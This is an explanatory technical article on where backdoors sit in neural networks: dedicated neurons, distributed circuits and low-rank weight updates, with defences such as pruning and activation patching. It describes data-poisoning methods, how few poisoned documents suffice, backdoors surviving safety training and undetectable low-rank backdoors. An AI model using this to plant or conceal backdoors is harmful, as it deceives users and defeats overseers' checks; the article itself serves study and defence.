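# How Backdoors Are Stored in Neural Networks: Dedicated Neurons, Distributed Circuits and Low-Rank Weight Changes

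## Background on backdoors, network components and fine-tuning

A backdoor in a neural network is a behaviour that someone has trained or edited into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs, the model works as its users expect. The trigger may be a patch of pixels in an image or a phrase in a text, and the behaviour may be a wrong label, a switch of language, or compliance with requests that the model would otherwise refuse. Something in the model's weights has to link the trigger to the behaviour. Accounts differ on whether this link is a few neurons that serve no other purpose, many components acting together, or a few directions in the change that fine-tuning made to the weights. More than one of these can be true of the same model, since a single direction in weight space can involve thousands of neurons.

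### Planting a backdoor and measuring it

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by data poisoning. They add training examples that pair the trigger with the output they want, and the network learns the association during ordinary training. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, did this to a small network that classifies images of handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, added bright pixels in the bottom right corner (a single pixel in one version, a small pattern in another), and labelled each copy as the next digit, so a marked 3 was labelled 4. The trained network had an average error of 0.48% on normal images, compared with 0.50% for an unpoisoned one, and gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of the marked images.

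The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly. An attacker wants a high ASR, and also high clean accuracy so that a user who tests the model only on normal data finds nothing wrong. In a second experiment, Gu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign detector to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on them. The ASR was 90.3%, and clean accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the unpoisoned detector. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

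For text, a good example is Gaperon-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Its developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. If an English passage ends with the mock-Latin phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues in French. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) measured an ASR of 98.9% in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. The model is convenient for studying how a trigger works internally because a language switch is harmless and easy to measure.

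### Why it matters where the backdoor sits

Further training does not reliably erase backdoors, so it matters how the weights store them. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained backdoors into language models and showed that the backdoors can survive standard safety training. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as part of the case for looking inside the model. A defender who knows which parameters or activations carry the backdoor can instead edit those directly.

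Planting a backdoor also takes fewer poisoned documents than people had assumed. Earlier work let the attacker control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model means an unrealistic amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead held the number of poisoned documents fixed while pretraining models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens. In fine-tuning, too, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack success rate when the number of poisoned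 examples stayed the same.

Together, these results don't demonstrate an attack on a finished product. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they point out that Hubinger's group did not plant theirs during pretraining. Souly's group did continue pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a language-switching backdoor on clean text alone, and the attack success rate slowly fell. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, although every version started with an almost perfect success rate. They decline to draw a conclusion from three such runs, but the difference is a hint that backdoors that behave alike may be stored differently in the weights.

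### Neurons and channels

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. In the simplest kind, layer $i$ multiplies the vector from the layer before by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector, and applies a nonlinear function $\phi$ to each coordinate:

$$a_i = \phi(W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

A neuron is one coordinate of $a_i$, and its value on a given input is its activation. A common choice of $\phi$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a neuron can be exactly zero on most inputs and active on only a few. This makes it possible to have a dedicated neuron, which the backdoor depends on but the network hardly uses on ordinary inputs.

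Most image classifiers are convolutional networks. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the image, and each filter produces a channel, a map of how strongly the filter responds at each position. Because all positions in a channel share the same weights, they detect the same pattern, so it makes sense to count the whole channel as one neuron. The digit classifier that Gu and colleagues attacked has only 16 channels in its first layer and 32 in its second.

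### The parts of a transformer

Language models are nearly all transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position, the residual stream. The vector starts as an embedding of the token, and every layer adds something to it:

$$x' = x + \sum_h \mathrm{head}_h(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x')$$

The formula leaves out a normalisation step. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at each position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The logits at the final position determine the next token. Gaperon-8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates.

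The attention heads move information between positions. A head takes some part of the stream at other tokens, weights those tokens by their relevance to the current one, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. In models that generate text from left to right, a head can draw only on the current and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers contain neurons, as defined above, typically four times as many per layer as the stream has coordinates. These layers work on each position separately, so a trigger phrase several tokens long needs attention heads to bring its pieces together.

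*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes two consequences of this additive design. First, the residual stream at any layer is the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs, so it can be split into the contributions of single heads and MLP layers. Second, the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that rotating it along with every matrix that connects to it gives the same model. A single coordinate of the stream therefore has no special meaning, and researchers look instead for directions (unit vectors) and subspaces (all combinations of a few directions). MLP neurons are different because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately. Finding that a backdoor occupies one direction in the residual stream therefore does not show that it occupies one neuron.

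### Weight updates, rank and LoRA

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on new data, and it is one of the places where an attacker can plant a backdoor. For each weight matrix, the weight update is the fine-tuned matrix minus the original, $\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_0$. The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits it into simple pieces ordered by size:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{R} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_R > 0$$

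Here the $v_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors on the input side of the matrix, the $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors on the output side, and the singular values $\sigma_i$ give the sizes of the pieces. Each piece multiplies the input's component along $v_i$ by $\sigma_i$ and adds that much of $u_i$ to the output. The number of pieces, $R$, is the rank. After ordinary fine-tuning, most updates have a high rank in this strict sense, if only because training leaves some noise in every direction, so it is more useful to look at how quickly the singular values fall. If a few large ones account for nearly all of the update, it is low-rank for practical purposes.

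LoRA (low-rank adaptation) imposes a low rank from the start. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the original matrix and train only an add-on made of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The trainer chooses $r$ in advance, and the rank of $BA$ cannot exceed it. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as an example of a matrix's width and uses a rank of 8. For a square matrix of that width, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 16.8 million.

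On some tasks, an $r$ of 1 works almost as well as an $r$ of 64. Hu and colleagues adapted two of the attention matrices in each layer of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020. On a task that turns questions into database queries, accuracy was 73.4% with rank 1 and 73.5% with rank 64. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, it was 91.3% and 91.4%. Hu and colleagues don't expect such a small rank to work for every task. If the task is in a different language from pretraining, for example, retraining the whole model could well do better. They also compared a trained rank-4 update with the matrix it modified, $W_0$, and found that the update mostly amplified, by a factor of about 21.5, directions that were already present in $W_0$ but not emphasised.

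A backdoored LoRA adapter has a low rank because whoever trained it set the cap, so the low rank alone isn't informative about the backdoor. It would be informative to find a backdoor that uses far fewer directions than the cap allows, or one that is low-rank after full fine-tuning, where every weight could change.

### Ablation and activation patching

A component may become active whenever the trigger appears without playing any part in the backdoor, so researchers test its role by intervening on it. In ablation, they set its activation to zero or to its average over a dataset and check whether the behaviour disappears. But ablation also removes whatever the component contributes to ordinary language use, so a model that stops switching to French may simply have stopped working.

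Activation patching is more selective. It copies one activation from one run of the model into another run on a slightly different input. Kulumba and colleagues used three runs on Gaperon-8B:

1. The clean run: an English passage followed by the trigger. The model leans towards French, and the researchers store its activations.
2. The corrupt run: the same input, with random noise in place of the trigger's embeddings. The model goes back to English.
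3. The patched run: the corrupt run again, with one component's activation replaced by the stored one.

In each run they measured the logit difference (LD), which here is the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average for a set of English ones. The effect of the component is then

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

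In a hypothetical example, if LD is 6 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupt run and 1 in the patched run, recovery is 5/10, or 50%. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the full effect. In patching, the clean run is the one that shows the behaviour under study. For a backdoor, this is the run *with* the trigger, whereas clean accuracy is measured on inputs without it.

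Patching can also go the other way, from the corrupt run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while corrupting it tests whether it is necessary. Suppose that a backdoor fires only if components A and B are both active. Restoring A alone then achieves nothing, but corrupting A alone breaks the backdoor. If either component is enough by itself, restoring A alone brings the backdoor back, but corrupting A alone changes nothing. A researcher who only corrupted components one at a time would wrongly dismiss both. Real models do have this kind of redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that become active when another head fails, and cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. Ablating components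 one at a time therefore tends to underestimate the importance of those with a backup.

Results also depend on how the input is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding random noise with swapping the key words for similar ones ("The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower"). In a search for the MLP layers that recall facts in OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, noise gave a peak two to five times as high as swapping did. They suspect that noise puts the model into states it never reaches on real text, and they recommend swapping. Recovery figures from studies that corrupt the trigger in different ways are therefore not directly comparable.

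### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether they contain a given piece of information. Kulumba and colleagues, for instance, trained one at each layer of Gaperon-8B to tell French from English, using residual stream activations on 30 pairs of sentences. A successful probe shows that the information is readable along a single direction in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

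A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without anyone naming the property in advance. Researchers train it to approximate each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, $\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j$, where $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_j$ is a feature direction, and most of the strengths $h_j$ are zero on any given input. They can then ablate a feature by setting its $h_j$ to zero, or steer the model by adding $d_j$ to the activations when no trigger is present. Antoun and colleagues use these interventions to distinguish features that only signal the trigger (detectors) from features that change the behaviour when edited (causal handles).

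## What dedicated, distributed and low-rank mean

The three descriptions of a backdoor can overlap because they refer to different properties. "Dedicated" refers to what particular neurons do, and "distributed" to how many components contribute to the backdoor. "Low-rank" is a property of a matrix, which may contain activations or weight changes.

### Three tests for a dedicated neuron

Take a set of neurons S, which may have only one member. It is dedicated to the backdoor if it passes three tests:

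1. Necessity: ablating S brings the ASR on triggered inputs down to about the level of a model without the backdoor.
2. Sufficiency: setting S to the values it takes under the trigger makes the model give the attacker's output on inputs that have no trigger.
3. Selectivity: ablating S hardly changes how well the model handles ordinary inputs.

A defender who only wants to delete neurons doesn't need to test for sufficiency. But the test helps distinguish neurons that carry the trigger signal from neurons that the attack merely needs in order to succeed. In a backdoor that switches the language to French, for instance, a neuron that handles French grammar might pass the necessity test, because the model can't write French without it. It would fail a selectivity test that included French text without the trigger. It would probably fail the sufficiency test too, because turning it on in the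 middle of an English passage probably wouldn't make the model switch to French.

None of the tests checks whether a neuron is active only when the trigger is present. Such a neuron is a detector in Antoun and colleagues' terms, but not necessarily a causal handle.

Real components often pass a test only to a degree. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for single neurons that signal a property of the text in Pythia, a family of language models from EleutherAI, and found some that fire almost only on French. Setting one such neuron to zero raised the prediction error (loss) on French text by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion, so a neuron can look specific to French and still be nearly dispensable.

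*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports an intermediate case. Four language models were asked whether short factual statements were true or false. In each model, the researchers found the one or two MLP neurons that mattered most and replaced their activations with those from a matching statement with the opposite truth value. This removed between 52.7% and 56.6% of the models' preference for the right answer. That is a high concentration for one or two neurons out of hundreds of thousands, but nearly half of the preference remained. A backdoor with the same profile would be neither dedicated to those neurons nor strongly distributed.

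### Counting components in sets

Ablating components one at a time and finding that none matters much isn't enough to show that a backdoor is distributed, because a backdoor with redundant components could give the same result. Under a better definition, a backdoor is distributed if the smallest set of components whose ablation stops it and the smallest set whose activation produces it are both large.

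Suppose that a backdoor fires whenever at least $m$ of $n$ neurons are active. Producing it then takes $m$ neurons, and stopping it takes $n-m+1$ ablations. With $n = 100$:

- If $m = 100$, ablating any one neuron stops the backdoor, and a researcher who uses only ablation will report a hundred essential neurons.
- If $m = 1$, any one neuron can produce the backdoor, but stopping it means ablating all hundred.
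- If $m = 50$, it takes 51 ablations to stop the backdoor and 50 activations to produce it, so experiments on single neurons show nothing either way.

The AND and OR circuits that Heimersheim and Nanda use to explain patching are the extremes, $m = n$ and $m = 1$.

Interpretability researchers also use "distributed" in a weaker sense. Gurnee and colleagues call a representation distributed if its direction doesn't coincide with a single neuron, even if it involves only two to five neurons. This definition concerns only the representation's direction, so we can't infer from it how many ablations it takes to stop a behaviour.

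### Low rank in activations and in weights

To measure the rank of a backdoor in activation space, researchers can run each of many inputs with and without the trigger, subtract the two activation vectors at some layer, and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix $D$. To measure it in weight space, they take the weight update $\Delta W$. For either matrix, the share of its squared size that the $k$ largest singular values account for is

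$$\rho_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i}\sigma_i^2}$$

The matrix is low-rank for practical purposes if $\rho_k$ is close to 1 for some $k$ far smaller than the matrix's width. The threshold for "close" is a choice, so a claim that a backdoor is low-rank needs to state the threshold used.

A low-rank weight update can add only a low-rank change to its own layer's output, but a low-rank change in output doesn't require a low-rank update. A rank-one update, for example, always adds a multiple of $u_1$, whatever input $h$ the layer receives. Later nonlinear layers may spread this change over more directions. A full-rank update can also shift the activations along a single direction if all triggered inputs produce roughly the same $h$.

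### An example with four neurons

Consider a hidden layer of four neurons that all have the value 1 under the trigger, so $h = (1, 1, 1, 1)$. Let $u$ be a unit vector in the layer's output that pushes the model towards the attacker's output. Fine-tuning could have changed the matrix that reads these neurons in any of the following ways:

$$A = u v^\top,\; v = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) \qquad B = 2u\,e_3^\top,\; e_3 = (0, 0, 1, 0) \qquad C = \tfrac{1}{2} I$$

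Update A draws equally on all four neurons and adds $(0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5)u = 2u$. Update B uses only neuron 3 and also adds $2u$. Both updates have rank one and give the same output on this input, but silencing neuron 3 reduces A's contribution to $1.5u$ and B's to zero.

Update C is half the identity matrix, so it copies half of each neuron's value into the matching output coordinate. It adds $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, the vector used as $u$ in the table.

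| Update | Rank | Singular values | Push along $u$ under the trigger | Push after silencing neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

Silencing neuron 3 removes a quarter of the push from both A and C. Judged by ablation, both would count as distributed, even though one has the lowest possible rank and the other the highest. Rank alone can't distinguish A from B, although their ablation results are nearly as different as they could be.

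The difference between A and B depends on the coordinates. Let $Q$ be a rotation of the hidden layer that turns $v$ into $e_3$. Replacing $h$ with $Qh$ and $A$ with $AQ^\top$ gives the same output, but $AQ^\top = u(Qv)^\top = u\,e_3^\top$, which uses only the third coordinate. The rotation makes a spread-out update sparse but leaves its rank at one, because multiplying by an invertible matrix never changes the rank. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a backdoor is more like A or B in the hidden layer of an MLP, but not in the residual stream, which has no privileged basis.

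An update that reads only $k$ neurons has only $k$ non-zero columns, so its rank is at most $k$. A few dedicated neurons therefore imply a low-rank change in the matrix that reads them, so a low-rank backdoor update is not evidence against dedicated neurons. It isn't good evidence for them either, because A is low-rank too.

### Neurons that serve several features

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to represent five artificial features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 90%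 of the time, the network represented all five, in directions that formed a pentagon.

Sharing works for rare features because they seldom appear together. If two independent features each appear with probability $p$, they appear together with probability $p^2$. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the benefit of representing a feature shrinks with $p$, while the most harmful kind of interference shrinks with $p^2$. A feature that appears once in a thousand inputs therefore gains much more from sharing than it loses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also treats rare features as natural candidates for superposition, and suggests that frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions with less interference.

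Triggers are rare by design, so this reasoning predicts that a backdoor from pretraining will share neurons with ordinary features. The prediction is weaker for fine-tuning on a dataset where a large fraction of the examples contain the trigger, because the trigger is no longer rare. The prediction extrapolates from toy models and ordinary text features, and none of these works tested it on a backdoor.

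Superposition affects the three tests differently. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer that respond to the phrase "social security". Each also fires on plenty of unrelated text, but the sum of their activations separates the phrase almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed. A model could well recognise a trigger phrase of several tokens in the same way. Three such neurons together might pass the necessity test, but they would fail the selectivity test, and a defender who deleted them would damage whatever else they do.

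A backdoor can also depend on one neuron that isn't dedicated. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a model in which each of 100 neurons represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Since the two kinds of text don't appear together, the model can use context to distinguish the two features. If a trigger shared a neuron with an ordinary feature in this way, ablation would locate the backdoor precisely, but the neuron would also represent the ordinary feature.

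Selectivity is also hard to establish, because any test of it depends on which ordinary inputs are sampled. One neuron in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model responds to many unrelated phrases, but when Gurnee and colleagues ran the model on 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest responses were to fragments of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who read only those 20 examples would take it for a specialised neuron. A backdoor makes selectivity even harder to establish, because a neuron that responds only to French in every available text may also respond to a trigger that none of those texts contain.

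### Redundant routes

When either of two neurons is enough to trigger the backdoor, ablating each one separately misses both. Automated searches that remove components one after another find one of the two, but the result is misleading. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) works through this case. Removing the first neuron changes nothing, so the search discards it permanently. Removing the second then makes the behaviour collapse, so the search keeps it. In the opposite order, it would have kept the other neuron. Two groups could therefore use the same method on the same model and each report a different backdoor neuron.

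Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, separates two forms of redundancy. In overdetermination, two sufficient causes act at the same time, like two stones that hit a bottle together. In preemption, one cause acts and blocks the other, which takes over only if the first is missing. Preemption is easier to discover because ablating the known component exposes its backup. Overdetermination offers no obvious place to start, short of testing sets of components. Mueller advises injecting activations as well as ablating them, which in effect tests both sufficiency and necessity.

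It isn't clear how often overdetermination happens. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in large language models, and that components with the same effect usually add up, so each one makes a measurable difference. The neurons in update A add up this way. But the ASR can miss the difference because it only measures whether the attack succeeded. If the attack needs a push of $1.2u$, silencing any one neuron in A leaves $1.5u$ and the ASR doesn't change. Silencing any two leaves $1.0u$ and the backdoor fails. The logit difference would have fallen at the first ablation, so it is the safer measure.

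*The Hydra Effect* (2023) treats the behaviour of backup heads as a form of self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. Instead of deleting the main neurons in their true-or-false task, they weakened the neurons' signal in steps, from its normal strength ($\lambda = 1$) through zero to a full reversal ($\lambda = -1$). A backup that switches on in an emergency should do nothing until the signal is nearly gone. What they found was close to a straight line,

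$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where $E_r$ is the contribution of a downstream component $r$ to the right answer. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and for 52 of these it was negative. These 52 are counterweights, which pull against the main neurons all along and ease off as the signal weakens.

Suppose that a backdoor neuron adds 2 to the logit difference and a counterweight responds by subtracting 0.5. Ablating the neuron removes both effects, so the logit difference falls by only 1.5. Ahmad and colleagues didn't study backdoors, so whether backdoors have counterweights is an open question. If they do, ablation will understate how much a backdoor depends on its main neurons.

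### Low rank by construction

A LoRA backdoor has low rank only because its trainer capped the rank of the change to each weight matrix. The cap applies to each matrix separately, so in a model with 32 layers, rank-8 adapters on one matrix per layer can use up to 256 directions in total. A LoRA backdoor can therefore still be distributed.

The rank of the backdoor itself is more informative. Like the number of neurons a backdoor needs, it can be defined by removal, as the smallest number of directions one has to remove from $\Delta W$ to stop the attack. If the backdoor needs all eight directions of a rank-8 adapter, the cap may well have kept the number from being higher. Repeating the training with a higher cap, or with none, would show whether it did.

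LoRA's cap on rank might even make a backdoor less compact. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning and found that the trigger changed the model's behaviour by 60% after LoRA and 100% after full fine-tuning. The fully fine-tuned backdoor was also easier to detect in the activations. One conjecture in the paper is that LoRA may force the backdoor to spread across the few directions available, while full fine-tuning can concentrate it in one. But the LoRA backdoor may also have been harder to detect because it worked less often and so left a weaker trace.

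Even when an update is low-rank without a cap on its rank, it must be compared with clean updates before its low rank can be treated as evidence of a backdoor. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found nearly identical singular values in poisoned and clean updates, so a concentrated spectrum doesn't by itself show that an update is poisoned.

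### From "low-rank" to "removable"

The practical appeal of low rank is the thought that if the update is low-rank, a defender can find the backdoor and cut it out. Written out in full, the argument is longer:

1. The update is low-rank.
2. The backdoor's directions are separable from the directions that do useful work.
3. A defender can identify them without knowing the trigger.
4. Removing them stops the backdoor.
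5. So a defender can find the backdoor and cut it out.

Premise 1 supports the argument less than it seems to. A defender who has the original weights can always remove a backdoor introduced by fine-tuning by discarding the whole update, but this also removes everything useful in the update. Low rank narrows the search to a few directions, but it doesn't show that any of them carries only the backdoor.

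Separability seems to depend on what the backdoor does. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) measured the overlap between backdoor directions and the direction associated with refusing requests, in the activations of two language models, Gemma and Qwen. For a backdoor that changes the sentiment of the output, the cosine similarity was 0.11 in Gemma and 0.29 in Qwen. For a backdoor that makes the model refuse, it was 0.51 and 0.66. At a cosine of 0.66, about 44% of the backdoor direction's squared length lies along the refusal direction, so deleting one would also remove much of the other. When refusal is represented by a four-dimensional subspace instead of a single direction, the sentiment backdoor's similarity rises to 0.40 and 0.59. Testing against only one direction for a useful behavior can therefore make a backdoor look more separable than it is.

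The SVD alone doesn't identify the backdoor. It sorts directions by size and makes them perpendicular, but a backdoor need not be large, or perpendicular to the legitimate part of the update. When singular values are equal, the SVD isn't even unique. For update C, any set of four perpendicular directions is as valid as any other. To find the backdoor, Yang and colleagues briefly fine-tune the original model on a few clean examples and look for directions in the suspect update that the clean one lacks. This requires the original weights and some suitable clean data, but not the trigger.

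If a standard assumption in computational complexity is right, no efficient method can be guaranteed to detect every low-rank backdoor. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove that an attacker can hide an essentially rank-one change in an image classifier so that detecting it is at least as hard as Sparse PCA, a statistical problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve in the relevant range. Backdoors from ordinary data poisoning may be much easier to find.

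Yang and colleagues removed the suspicious directions from the update, which brought the ASR to zero in their main experiments on two vision-language models and six attacks. When they kept only those directions, the ASR was low. In terms of the three tests, the directions were necessary but not sufficient, because the backdoor also relied on the part of the update that served the legitimate task. Removal works as long as the directions are necessary, but confirming that they are requires measuring the ASR afterwards, since a backdoor with a second route through another matrix would survive. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't make this measurement, unlike researchers who planted the backdoor themselves.

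## Trigger neurons in image classifiers

The case for dedicated neurons dates back to 2017, when Gu and colleagues backdoored a digit classifier and a traffic-sign detector. They plotted the 16 filters in the digit classifier's first layer and found a few that seemed to recognise only the trigger, a pattern of bright pixels in the corner. They found no such filters in the first layer of the traffic-sign detector, whose trigger was a sticker on the sign. They then compared the average activation of each channel in the detector's last convolutional layer on clean and triggered images. Three groups of channels were active only when the sticker was present, and the sticker hardly affected the rest of the layer.

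The difference in depth may come from how much the triggers vary. The digit trigger always has the same size and position, so a single small filter can match it. Stickers on road signs appear at many sizes and angles, and Gu and colleagues suggest that the network builds a detector for them over several layers, as it does for other complex shapes. A search confined to one layer can therefore miss the trigger neurons.

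Average activations only show that these channels detect the trigger, not that they affect the output. Gu and colleagues also multiplied the channels' incoming weights by a factor $k$, then retrained the later layers on clean Swedish traffic signs, as someone who had downloaded the model might do. Without amplification, the Swedish network correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of signs with the trigger. These figures fell to 68.3% and 45.1% at $k = 20$, and to 59.4% and 30.8% at $k = 100$, so the channels do affect the output. The drop in clean accuracy suggests that they also matter for clean images, but this evidence is weak, because multiplying a neuron's weights without changing its bias can activate a neuron that a negative bias had kept silent.

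### Pruning the channels that clean images don't use

If backdoor channels are idle on clean images, a defender can look for them without knowing the trigger. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, built a defence on this idea:

1. Run clean images through the network and record the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer.
2. Delete (prune) the channels one at a time, starting with the least active, and measure clean accuracy after each deletion.
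3. Stop when clean accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen amount.
4. Fine-tune what remains on clean data.

Liu and colleagues tested pruning on a face recogniser with a pair of sunglasses as the trigger, a spoken-digit recogniser with a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign detector with a Post-it note. Pruning went through roughly three phases. It first removed channels that were inactive on all inputs, which changed nothing. It then removed channels that only triggered inputs activated, and the attack success rate fell sharply while clean accuracy stayed high. Finally, it removed channels that clean inputs use, and clean accuracy fell too. When the researchers stopped at a four-point loss of clean accuracy, the attack success rate had dropped from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

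The middle phase is what we would expect from dedicated neurons. But the ASR collapsed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's channels were pruned, and that share is a poor measure of the backdoor's size because many of those channels contributed to neither task. The defender can't measure the ASR without the trigger, so they have to keep pruning until clean accuracy drops.

Liu and colleagues argue that pruning must come before fine-tuning because a neuron that is inactive on every clean image receives no gradient, so fine-tuning on clean data doesn't change its weights. Their results only partly fit this explanation. Fine-tuning without pruning left the attack success rate at 92.1% for traffic signs and 43.5% for speech, but it removed the face backdoor completely. Either the backdoor channels in the face network were not entirely inactive on clean faces, or fine-tuning changed the layers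 around them enough to stop the backdoor from working. Pruning followed by fine-tuning reduced the success rate to 0% for faces, 2.0% for speech and 28.8% for traffic signs, and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The traffic-sign rate is hard to bring to zero because any wrong label counted as a success in that attack.

### Raising one neuron at a time

*ABS* (Artificial Brain Stimulation; Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) searches for trigger neurons by their effect on the output instead of their activity on clean data. Let $z_y(x; h_j = v)$ be the network's score for label $y$ on a clean input $x$ with neuron $j$ set to $v$. The procedure raises $v$ in steps and records the scores. If one label's score climbs steeply regardless of the input, the method flags the neuron as a possible trigger neuron.

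A suspect neuron may not be part of a backdoor. For example, a neuron that responds to wheels might push almost any image towards "car" if its activation is raised far enough. ABS therefore reverse-engineers a trigger from the stimulation results to confirm that the neuron is compromised, as the thesis *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks* describes. For complex triggers, the thesis adds a separate method for distinguishing features an attacker injected from natural ones.

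With a single clean input per label, ABS detected over 90% of the backdoored models in most settings. Stimulating a neuron comes close to testing whether it is sufficient to produce the attacker's label, which pruning doesn't test. The results are therefore good evidence that one neuron can often push the output strongly towards that label. They don't show that the backdoor depends on that neuron, and the method may miss a backdoor that requires several neurons to be active together.

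### Neurons that are sensitive to small weight changes

Backdoored networks also break more easily when someone tampers with their weights, as Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, discovered. They multiply the incoming weights of each neuron by $1+\delta_k$ and its bias by $1+\xi_k$, and choose these factors to do as much damage as possible on clean images:

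$$\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in\,[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]^n} L\big((1+\delta)\odot w,\;(1+\xi)\odot b\big)$$

Here $L$ is the average loss on a small set of clean images, $n$ is the number of neurons, $\epsilon$ limits the size of the changes, and $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's own factor. Wu and Wang applied this to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. At the same $\epsilon$, backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one, and in most of those errors they predicted the attacker's label, although none of the images contained the trigger.

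For example, a ReLU neuron might have a weighted input of 2 on clean images and a bias of −2.5. The sum is negative, so the neuron outputs zero. Raising the weights by 40% and shrinking the bias by 40% gives $2.8 - 1.5 = 1.3$, so the neuron is active without the trigger. If it pushes the network towards the attacker's label, clean images will start to receive that label.

Relabelling poisoned images as the target class also makes that class larger than the others, which could by itself have made the network favour it. To test this, Wu and Wang trained a clean network on a dataset with the same imbalance. It was about as robust as the ordinary clean network, so the imbalance doesn't explain the sensitivity.

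Their defence, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), gives every neuron a mask value $m_k$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its incoming weights, and solves

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\,b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\;(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

The term with $\alpha$ keeps the masked network accurate on clean images, and the other makes it hard to break by tampering. In practice, the procedure alternates between the two optimisations:

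1. Start with all masks at 1.
2. Take one step that changes $\delta$ and $\xi$ to raise the loss on a batch of clean images.
3. Take one step that changes the masks to lower the whole expression in brackets.
4. After 2,000 rounds, prune every neuron whose mask is below 0.2.

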